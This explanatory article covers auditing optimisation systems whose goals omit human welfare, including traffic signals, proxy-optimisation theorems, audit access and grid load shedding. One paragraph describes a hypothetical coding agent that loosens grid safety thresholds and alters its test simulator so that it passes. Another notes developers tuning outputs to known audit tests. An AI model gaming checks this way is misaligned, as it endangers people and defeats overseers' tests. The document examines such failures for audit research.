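# Auditing optimisation systems whose goals leave out human welfare

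## What these systems are and what an audit of one looks at

An optimisation system is software that searches a set of possible decisions for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Grid operators use such systems to schedule power stations, and ride-hailing companies and some retailers use them to set prices. The measure is usually cost or revenue. When it leaves out the people affected by the decisions, the best-scoring decision can make those people worse off even if the software has no faults. An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, carried out by its operator or by someone else. Auditors can look for this kind of harm, but what they find depends heavily on the standard they apply and how much of the system they can see.

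### Objective, decisions and constraints

Traffic lights are a convenient small example. In *A CASP-based Solution for Traffic Signal Optimisation*, Tarzariol, Maratea and Vallati (2025) studied a 1.3-kilometre stretch of road in Huddersfield, northern England, that has six junctions and carries traffic between the town's ring road and two motorways.

The objective function is the quantity that the system has to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is average traffic delay, and smaller is better. The available decisions are the signal timings: at the end of each cycle of lights, the software picks the next timing plan for each junction from a predefined list. Constraints are conditions that every decision must meet, however much breaking one would improve the objective. Each green stage has a minimum and a maximum length, and so does the whole cycle. The order of the stages cannot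 change. Between stages every light at the junction shows red, so that pedestrians can cross and the last vehicles can clear. In symbols, the problem is to

minimise f(x) over all x in X, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i,

where x is a full set of timings, X the set of timings on offer, f(x) the delay they cause and each gᵢ one of the limits.

Tarzariol and colleagues illustrate the choice with a 25-second cycle. One plan gives the first stream of traffic 12 seconds of green and the second 7, while the other gives them 8 and 11. Both include 6 seconds of all-red for pedestrians. The software can therefore shift green time between streams of cars as traffic changes, but the pedestrians' time is fixed. Pedestrians enter the problem only through that constraint, since f(x) does not include how long they waited at the kerb.

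The software counts the vehicles that pass along chosen stretches of road in a given time instead of measuring delay directly, on the reasoning that more vehicles getting through means less time in queues. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they really want.

### What "non-human objective" means

A non-human objective is an objective function with no term for the welfare of the people affected. The phrase does not imply that the machine has desires. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so a robot may count as an agent while it is running and as a piece of metal once it is scrapped. A signal optimiser has a goal in this sense. Its operator, the company or public body that runs the system, chooses that goal.

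Whether an objective counts as non-human also depends on which people are considered. The Huddersfield objective includes delay, which matters to people in cars, but it leaves out pedestrians. An objective made of revenue alone has no term for any customer's welfare.

The effect of the operator's choice is easiest to see when the hardware stays the same. *Algorithms are driving the digitisation of our energy system*, an account by Australian researchers of their work on neighbourhood batteries, describes several ways of running such a battery. One algorithm charges and discharges it to cut carbon emissions, and another keeps locally generated solar power in the neighbourhood. A third follows a fixed daily timer, so it earns less than it could, but residents can understand and check it. The researchers found that some of these values conflict, so no algorithm can simply add them all together.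 They also expect design to drift towards whatever is easy to quantify, because an algorithm that maximises the owner's revenue is simple to write, while nobody quite knows how to write one that maximises residents' autonomy.

### Three faults in a goal

The most obvious fault is that the objective function omits something people care about, such as the time pedestrians spend waiting at the kerb. According to the signals firm JCT Consultancy, traffic is the default stage at a traditional crossing, and people on foot have to wait their turn. In May 2021 Transport for London (TfL) reversed the default at 18 crossings, which now show green to pedestrians until a vehicle approaches. TfL (2022) reported that pedestrians at the average site saved a combined 1.3 hours a day, while general traffic lost at most 11 seconds per journey and sometimes gained time. These figures are hard to compare because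 one is a daily total and the other is per journey. If each vehicle lost 11 seconds, about 425 vehicles a day would offset the pedestrians' saving. But 11 seconds was the worst result at any site, and neither figure includes the 13 per cent rise in pedestrians' compliance with the signals. By March 2025, London had 21 such crossings and 14 more on the way (Ames, 2025, *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings*).

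London changed a default rule, but one can also add the omitted value to the score. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) compares signal controllers that give green to the movements with the greatest build-up of traffic. A version that counted waiting pedestrians as well as vehicles matched the baseline controller on delay per person at one level of traffic and clearly beat it at all the others, though the gain shrank as traffic grew. Adding a constraint that capped pedestrians' waiting time at 60 seconds left both drivers and pedestrians waiting longer than counting pedestrians in the score did. Leaving a value out is therefore sometimes merely wasteful, but it can be much worse, since theorems show that maximising an incomplete goal can reduce the things it leaves out.

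Another fault is to include the value but measure it badly. In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg first used an algorithm to allocate school places, and its goal included distance, preferences and capacity. Charlotta Kronblad, in *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026), describes hundreds of children given places miles from home, across rivers and fjords. According to a short summary of the case, PulseAugur's *Swedish algorithm wrongly assigned hundreds of students to distant schools*, this happened because the software measured distance in a straight line, in a city with a major river. Straight-line distance is a good proxy for a child's journey in places without such barriers, but it can greatly understate the journey when the child has to cross a river.

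Other goals serve one party and harm another. Korinek and Balwit imagine Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system succeeds, political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark carries on regardless. The polarisation is an externality, a harm or benefit to people whom the decision-maker does not take into account.

In a second version of the story, the system and its effects are the same, but the polarisation dismays Mark, who had never thought of it. The fault is now that the goal is too narrow for Mark's own purposes. The two versions differ only in what the operator knew and wanted, so an auditor can't tell them apart from the system's outputs. The difference matters a great deal for the remedy, because a dismayed operator will fix the goal when someone points out the problem, while an indifferent one needs a reason to fix it.

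### Working as intended, and still doing harm

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever externalities it imposes. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Gothenburg's system was not directly aligned, since the city presumably did not want children to cross fjords to get to school. The indifferent Mark's system is directly aligned. An engineer who tests it against its specification will rightly pass it, because the harm comes from the specification.

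Social alignment is much harder to define. In principle one could write a social welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for society as a whole, but different formulas can rank the same two plans in opposite orders. Suppose a timing plan saves a thousand drivers ten seconds each but keeps one wheelchair user waiting five minutes longer. A formula that adds up everyone's welfare would probably favour the plan, while one that looks only at the worst-off person probably would not. Voting will not always resolve such conflicts either. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking. They therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system violates social alignment when its choices contradict what members of society generally agree on.

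That leaves a lot out. It also means that an externality is not a fault in itself. For example, a company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies allow this. An auditor therefore needs someone to write down a narrower test than "the welfare of everyone affected".

### Why operators use narrow goals anyway

There are good reasons to run systems this way. Delegation is worthwhile when the agent is more capable, knows more or saves time, but only if it has some freedom to act. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, accepts that automation improves efficiency and opens up new solutions to complex problems, but also creates risks to privacy and of discrimination. In Huddersfield, an earlier planning model for the same road produced better timings, on average, than those in the historical records. Tarzariol and colleagues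 then improved on that model's plans over short time horizons. Spending less time in queues benefits people, even if the objective counts only vehicles.

Anyone with the data can also check whether a system met a narrow goal, such as reducing delay. There is no such test for a goal like "the good of the town", and Korinek and Balwit warn that a bad welfare function does social harm even when the intentions behind it are good. They add that bias in lending is easier to establish with algorithms than it was when individual loan officers made the decisions. When software applies one written rule to everyone, an auditor can at least examine that rule.

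### What makes a check an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They wrote this definition for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI, but it applies just as well to audits of a pricing engine or a grid scheduler. Such an audit needs a standard, an auditor and access to evidence.

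The choice of standard can decide the result. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a job-matching service that Barcelona's city council runs on a commercial search platform, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. On that standard the service passes. But for mid-salary jobs it shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men. The ratio of the two rates is 0.786, under the 0.80 that US guidelines treat as a sign of adverse impact. (EU and Spanish law set no such number, so the audit borrowed one.)

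Published work on AI audits often leaves the auditor's role undefined. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, start from aerospace, where audits require an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so that a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They then reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model itself. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly left out the auditor's position and qualifications. Mökander argues that independence contributes to the objectivity of the evaluation, but independent auditors tend to have less access. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the profession expects internal auditors to have unrestricted access to data, records,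 systems, property and personnel. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that outsiders typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Testing behaviour on the cases the auditor thinks to try |
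| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Better-aimed tests |
| White-box | The system's full inner workings | Examining components separately and tracing a result to its source |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, documents, data, internal test results | Tracing a problem to a decision someone made during design |

Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff and records of how the organisation made its decisions. An auditor could use this sort of evidence to tell the two Marks apart.

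For an optimisation system, the deeper kinds of access let the auditor read the objective function and the constraints. With black-box access, the auditor has to infer them from decisions, and different objectives can produce the same decisions under the conditions the auditor observes. For example, someone with a stopwatch at a Huddersfield crossing could measure how long pedestrians wait, but could not tell from those times whether the objective gives their waiting a small weight or none.

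*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that black-box access is not enough, because the results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Both points seem right. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell had five years of records but not the platform's matching logic, which the vendor had not shown even to the agency that used it. The records were enough to establish disparities, but not to determine whether they came from the pool of candidates, the platform's filters or the judgement of the agency's analysts. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rating scale that reserves its lowest grade for systems the auditor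 could not see well enough to judge.

### Monitoring and constraints

Monitoring differs from auditing mainly in its timing. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes monitors as running continuously and detecting violations as they happen, whereas auditing is mostly retrospective. In the Barcelona records, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, so competent auditors working in those two years would have reported quite different systems. Neither could have said whether the service had become fairer, because shortlisting rates for everyone had roughly halved over the same period. Galdón-Clavell concludes that operators should evaluate such systems continuously, and that the resulting record would also give later auditors more evidence. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep audits of things that change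 slowly, such as governance, along with extra reviews after a major change or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

A constraint acts earlier than a monitor or an audit because it removes options before the software can select them. The Huddersfield software cannot select a plan without all-red time, so nobody has to catch one afterwards. A monitor at the same junction might raise an alert whenever a pedestrian has waited two minutes. An auditor might review a year of those alerts and find that nobody had written a constraint on how long pedestrians wait.

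## Why maximising an incomplete goal can lower what it leaves out

Pedestrians at the Huddersfield junctions keep their 6 seconds of all-red only because a constraint fixes that length. No vehicle moves during those seconds, so if the software could choose the length, the plan that got the most vehicles through would tend to have the shortest all-red period allowed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its proof assumes little more than a limited resource and an objective that leaves something out.

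### The model

A list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L) describes the state of the world, with one number for each thing that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call these things attributes. True utility, U(s), measures how good the whole state is and rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound, or floor.

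The software maximises a proxy instead of U. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The other attributes are the omitted values. All three functions are continuous, so a small enough change in the state changes each function only slightly.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that U assumes there is a correct way to weigh one person's welfare against another's. The model shows that a separate problem remains even if this assumption holds.

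### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

The first theorem is that if the software settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose the software has settled on the best-scoring state s*, but some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.

1. Lower k slightly, keeping it above the floor. The cost falls, because C rises with every attribute. The proxy score stays the same, because it does not depend on k.
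2. The lower cost leaves some slack. Because C is continuous, a small increase in some attribute j that the proxy does include will fit within it.
3. The proxy rises with j, so the new state is feasible and scores higher than s*.

That contradicts the assumption that s* was the best-scoring state, so k must have been at its floor all along.

The argument depends on step 1, where giving up some of k frees resources for something else, but not on how the software searches or how much people value k. One of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rightly complains that the result depends heavily on these "strictly increasing" assumptions and that a cursory reader could miss this. If lowering an omitted value frees nothing that the objective can use, the theorem gives no reason to expect that value to fall.

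As Neth notes, the theorem also describes only where the process ends, not how fast the software gets there, and the end state need not be bad, since the same state sometimes maximises both the proxy and true utility.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

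Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0. Without this floor, pushing diversity from −1 to −2 would use up budget instead of freeing it, because its square would rise from 1 to 4, and step 1 of the proof would fail. The best feasible state gives each attribute 5, for a true utility of 20. Maximising revenue plus engagement instead gives those two attributes 7.07 each and leaves the other two at 0, for a true utility of 14.14.

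In this example, the system starts from a simple chronological feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6, 6). The table shows one route it could take from there.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first step raises both the proxy score and true utility, even though diversity and well-being each fall from 6 to 5. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy score but lowering true utility by 1.86. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, true utility also rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two of the four attributes the proxy contains.

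They explain the turn with a quantity called sensitivity, which is roughly how much true utility would rise if a little more of the budget went to a given attribute. It equals the attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, which here is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. At (7, 7, 1, 1) it is 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, so the same move loses about seven times as much true utility as it gains. The software continues anyway because the proxy gives diversity no weight.

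### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns how far true utility can fall. For any level of true utility, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the problem meets a condition Neth calls Compactness, which requires that for every level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u form a compact set.

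A set of points is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Here, this means that if you keep changing the world in one direction, you eventually reach a state that either needs more resources than are available or is worth less than u. The condition does not take the floors into account.

One of Neth's examples illustrates the theorem with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. With both floors at 0, the software ends at a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of 0. Lowering the floor for beauty to −5 raises happiness only to 4.32 and reduces true utility to −0.68. Lowering it further makes true utility fall without limit, while happiness stays below 4.33.

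Neth also gives a case where Compactness fails. Let the limit be x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y and the proxy y. Each unit of x that the software gives up allows one more unit of y, which always adds twice as much true utility as the lost x took away, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. The danger therefore comes from trades that start out worthwhile and stop being so, which is common where each extra unit of a good brings less benefit than the last.

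### Neth's objections

If the recommendation system instead starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), a feed worth 12 that leaves much of the budget unused, it ends in the same place as before, worth 14.14, which is now an improvement. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one is an improvement. Neth's first objection is that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees a loss only if floors are low enough, and real floors may not be.

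Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility never falls below some level, then the set of feasible states with at least that much utility includes every feasible state. This set is not compact, because the attributes can take ever lower values. But a lower limit does not prevent the software from reducing utility. Neth applies an S-shaped curve to the sum of happiness and beauty, so that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the software's choice stay the same, so from a start of (3, 3) that choice still lowers utility, even though Compactness now fails.

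Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. With the first theorem, this implies that the proxy's optimum is never the true optimum. The recommendation example satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has 5 of everything. But an operator cannot tell from Minimal Balance whether the software will make things worse than they are now.

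Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and matters so much that every feasible state with it at its floor is worse than the present. Given the first theorem, maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. In the example, the best feasible state with diversity at 0 has 5.77 of each of the other three attributes, for a total of 17.32. Actual Balance therefore holds for the start worth 18 but not for the start worth 12.

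Actual Balance is sufficient for loss but not necessary. It compares the present state with the best state in which diversity is at its floor, which is worth 17.32. A start at (4, 4, 4, 4) is worth 16, so the condition fails. The software still ends lower, at 14.14, because this proxy pushes well-being to its floor too.

Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. That is a reasonable guess about long-established arrangements but a poor one about a neglected service, where there may be little to lose. Actual Balance has the advantage of needing only a ranking of states from better to worse, while Compactness depends on the numbers assigned to those states.

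Ideal proxy loss measures the damage as the gap between the best feasible state and the one the proxy leads to, here 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. Actual proxy loss measures it as the drop from the starting state to the end state, which is 3.86 for the better feed and −2.14 for the worse one, so an operator with the worse feed can truthfully report an improvement. But if the software had spent the unused budget on revenue and engagement and then stopped, the feed would have reached 5.83, 5.83, 4 and 4, worth 19.66.

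### Goodhart's law

People often sum up results like these as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may be genuine but depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Strathern's essay *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about audits of British universities.

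Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for measurement error. No inexact measure avoids this.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** acting on the system breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind itself.
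- **Adversarial:** other people respond to the measure, as in the story, possibly a legend, of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

The first theorem describes something slightly different, because the proxy in the recommendation example keeps measuring revenue and engagement accurately throughout. Neth suggests that the theorem explains why some correlations vanish. Revenue and well-being may have risen together in past data, but software that maximises revenue will lower well-being to raise revenue if the two compete for the same resource.

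A proxy can stop correlating with its goal without causing harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and prove that the outcome of optimising it depends on how often extreme errors occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher proxy scores keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases approaches zero. An auditor who finds that a proxy no longer tracks its goal therefore has reason to investigate further, but has not yet shown that anyone is worse off.

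Including everything in the objective does not remove the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that contain every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. It gives the example of a restaurant system that values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and shows that at least one such proxy is maximised by sacrificing satisfaction completely. The effect is milder in the recommendation example. If the designers add diversity and well-being to the objective but give them a third of the weight of the other two, the software ends at about 6.71, 6.71, 2.24 and 2.24. That outcome is worth 17.89, far better than 14.14 but still just below the starting value of 18.

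### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. Setting a higher minimum for the omitted attributes limits the loss in a similar way. They concede that it is hard to make software avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that holding things constant can be undesirable, because the software would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if the proxy left out the tree's height.

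Another remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the software might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore assumes that the software is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the proxy. If the proxy then consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small enough step that raises the proxy also raises true utility. A person reviews the new state, picks the attributes that are now the most sensitive, and repeats. This works only if the software changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews and does not obstruct the reviews.

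Combining the two gives the strongest result. At each interval, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. The process then converges to the best feasible state if Compactness holds and the utility and cost functions are suitably smooth and regular.

Neth and the same reviewer object that the interval method requires knowing true utility to work out the sensitivities. Someone who knew true utility could maximise it directly, so the objection seems decisive to me. The theorems therefore support reviewing objectives regularly, but they don't give operators a procedure to follow.

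Neth recommends a less demanding approach called chill optimisation, which is to build the best proxy possible, optimise for it, and stop if things get worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. This only requires knowing whether things are getting better or worse, though even that can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or something else, such as a natural disaster, is making things worse at the same time. The approach may not find the best state, and things might get worse from the first step. Neth thinks watching several proxies at once also helps, but they can all miss the same value.

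Some theory supports stopping optimisation early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove Goldilocks' Law: under mild conditions, there is an imperfect objective and a level of optimisation at which the result is better than doing nothing, even where a much more capable system pursuing a fixed objective would cause a catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The proof shows that a suitable level of optimisation exists, but not how to find it in a real grid.

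### What an auditor can use

The theory is most useful for deciding where to look. An auditor can begin by asking both the operator and the people affected what they care about, then listing whatever the objective function leaves out. Later tests will not cover any value missing from this list.

The auditor next asks which of those values compete with the objective for a resource. In Huddersfield, all-red time and green time share the same cycle, so an objective based on vehicles creates pressure to shorten all-red time. The objective also leaves out the readability of the street signs, but making them harder to read would not get more cars through. An auditor with limited time can usually skip checking values of that kind.

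Then the auditor has to find out how low each competing value can fall. This floor may be physical, legal or written into the software, and it may come from a constraint meant for something else. The Huddersfield software, for example, caps the length of each green stage, which also limits how long pedestrians wait at the kerb, because they can cross between stages. Where the floor is lower than the present level, Actual Balance suggests asking whether people would prefer things as they are to the best arrangement possible with this value at its floor. If they would, the first theorem implies an eventual loss if the software keeps maximising the same objective. Otherwise, the auditor still has to work out what maximising this particular objective would do.

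Auditors need to settle the baseline first. The two cases have the same software, objective and end state, but because they start from different feeds, one audit would report harm and the other an improvement. Also reporting ideal proxy loss, even as a rough estimate, would show that both cases fall well short of what was possible.

Maximising a system's scores can lead to disaster even if operators show that the scores match people's judgements in nearly every case sampled. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. The system values three of them exactly as people do, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Software that maximises the score will choose the crash every time. They also prove that, in a world that varies continuously, any test that compares sampled scores with people's judgements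 and tolerates even slight disagreement will pass some disastrous objective. They admit that the objectives in the proof are contrived, and the result does not show how often such objectives arise in practice. Even so, auditors have good reason to examine the states that the system scores highest, and not just a random sample.

A better optimiser can also do harm even if the objective stays the same. In the table, software that reaches a proxy score of only 10 leaves people with a true utility of 20, while a more powerful version that reaches a proxy score of 14.14 leaves them with a true utility of 14.14. An operator would therefore learn little about the second version from an audit of the first, so an upgrade to the solver warrants a new audit, just as a new objective does.

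## How a power grid's software decides who loses supply and who pays

A power grid has the kind of resource limits that the theorems assume, because its power stations can produce only so much electricity and its lines can carry only so much. Scheduling software normally calculates the cheapest way to meet everyone's demand. When no schedule can meet it, operators use load shedding, which means deliberately cutting some customers' electricity to keep the rest of the grid within its limits. The calculations for scheduling and load shedding depend heavily on customers' locations on the network but contain no information about who those customers are.

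### Scheduling at least cost

Scheduling starts with a forecast of demand at each place. The software ranks the available power stations by running cost and calls on the cheapest first, until supply matches demand. The resulting flows also have to fit on the lines. Where they don't, the software turns a cheap station down and a dearer one up. Solvers handle all of this as one problem:

minimise Σ cⱼpⱼ subject to Σ pⱼ = Σ Dᵢ, 0 ≤ pⱼ ≤ Pⱼ and |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ.

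Here pⱼ is the output of station j, cⱼ its cost per megawatt-hour and Pⱼ its capacity. Dᵢ is the demand at place i, fₖ the flow on line k and Fₖ the most the line can safely carry.

Suppose districts A and B each use 100 megawatts (MW). A distant station can supply both for $20 per megawatt-hour, and a small station in A can generate for $60. One line carries all the power that the distant station sends to A and half of what it sends to B. If the distant station supplied everyone, the line would carry 100 + 50 = 150 MW, but its limit is 120 MW. The software therefore runs the station in A at 30 MW, and the total cost rises from $4,000 to $5,200 an hour.

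The same solution gives a price at each place, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. The price is $20 next to the distant station and $60 in A, because the line is full and only the local station can provide more. In B it is $40. An extra megawatt for B would put another 0.5 MW on the full line, so the station in A would have to generate 0.5 MW more to make room. Half of the extra energy would therefore cost $20 per megawatt-hour and half would cost $60. A's price is the highest purely because of the wiring. Many retail tariffs average these prices over a wide area, so households may never see the difference on their bills.

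### Cutting the least total load

Now suppose that the station in A breaks down. The line needs 30 MW of relief, and the operator can get it only by cutting customers off. In *Fairly Extreme*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) set out the standard version of this problem, called minimum load shedding. If dᵢ is the amount cut at place i, the software has to

minimise Σ dᵢ subject to Σ pⱼ = Σ (Dᵢ − dᵢ), 0 ≤ dᵢ ≤ Dᵢ,

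along with the same limits on stations and lines as before. One megawatt cut in A relieves the line by 1 MW, and one cut in B relieves it by 0.5 MW. With a and b for the two cuts, the problem becomes

minimise a + b subject to a + 0.5b ≥ 30, with a and b between 0 and 100.

The solution cuts 30 MW in A and none in B (a = 30, b = 0). Each megawatt spared in A would require cutting two in B, so making the whole cut in B would take 60 MW.

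If the same line overloads again next week, the software will make the same cut. After ten such events of an hour each, A will have lost 300 megawatt-hours and B nothing, because the formula doesn't take earlier cuts into account. The formula also contains no data on income or race, but its cuts can still fall on the same group every time. Whether that group is poorer or richer depends on whether housing in A is cheap or expensive.

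Operators do cut load to relieve lines. During a winter storm in February 2021, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, and a local transmission company cut 140 MW for this reason, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*. (NERC oversees the reliability of North American grids.)

An operator can also attach a weight wᵢ to each place and minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ. In the example, the whole cut stays in A until A's weight is more than twice B's. Then it all moves to B, which loses 60 MW. Weights can protect a hospital, but they don't spread the cuts evenly among everyone else. Sundar and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small test grid with ten places that use power. They ran 9,765 damage scenarios, each with five broken lines, and scored the cuts on the Gini index, which is 0 when every place loses the same amount and 1 when one place takes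 the entire cut. The average was 0.86. Doubling the weight on two places moved cuts onto others and lowered the average only to 0.85. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because the surviving lines often make an equal split impossible.

Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, schedule generation and supply cuts together by minimising the cost of generation plus a penalty of $500,000 for each megawatt-hour not supplied. The penalty is the same everywhere, so power for a home ventilator counts the same as power for a heated pool. In their test of a grid-wide shortage, a grid with 518 MW of demand loses its largest station and has only 440 MW of capacity left. The cuts fall on just three places, one of which loses almost all its supply. The formula allows this because the cut at any place can be as large as that place's demand.

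In a shortage of this kind, saving a megawatt helps roughly as much in one place as in another, so small differences, such as the energy lost on the way to a remote customer, can determine who loses power. Fang and colleagues could spread the cuts far more evenly by shedding only about 1 MW more in total than the concentrated solution did.

### Shutting lines off to prevent fires

Power lines sometimes start wildfires, so utilities in California switch some of them off in dangerous weather. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, treat this as load shedding with fire risk added:

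minimise α × (demand cut ÷ total demand) + (1 − α) × (risk from lines left on ÷ risk from all lines).

The operator chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. A higher α puts more weight on keeping the power on and less on preventing fires. The usual limits still apply, and a line that is switched off carries no power.

With α at 0.5, switching off a line that accounts for 2 per cent of the fire risk improves the model's score as long as it cuts less than 2 per cent of demand. A long line to a small town can easily meet that condition, because the model adds up risk along the line's length and the town uses little power. The town could lose supply on every day of high fire danger, much as district A does whenever its line overloads.

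Kody and colleagues simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on an artificial grid of 120 lines, mapped onto southern California and parts of Arizona and Nevada. Without any fairness term, the software removed 92.8 per cent of the fire risk by cutting 13.7 per cent of demand. The artificial grid has unusually many generators and alternative routes, so a real grid would probably have to cut more demand for the same reduction in risk. The risk index was based on conditions such as wind, rain and temperature, so a line beside a town counts the same as one in empty country with the same weather, although a fire would do very different harm in the two places.

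It is less clear how widely utilities use such formulas. Sundar and colleagues write that operators routinely use some variant of minimum load shedding, even for fire shutoffs, but the work they cite on shutoffs is a research proposal. According to Kody and colleagues, utilities typically switch off every line whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This method also takes no account of who loses power, and it doesn't even involve searching for a combination of lines that would reduce the total amount of power cut.

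### Who chose where to cut in Texas

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri raised demand for heating across Texas while power stations failed in the cold. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered load shedding that lasted nearly three days. The cuts on 15 and 16 February ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 MW, or 14 to 28 per cent of ERCOT's peak load, according to *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the US federal energy regulator, FERC. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues, 2022) gives an official death toll of 246, mostly from hypothermia, and cites estimates closer to 700.

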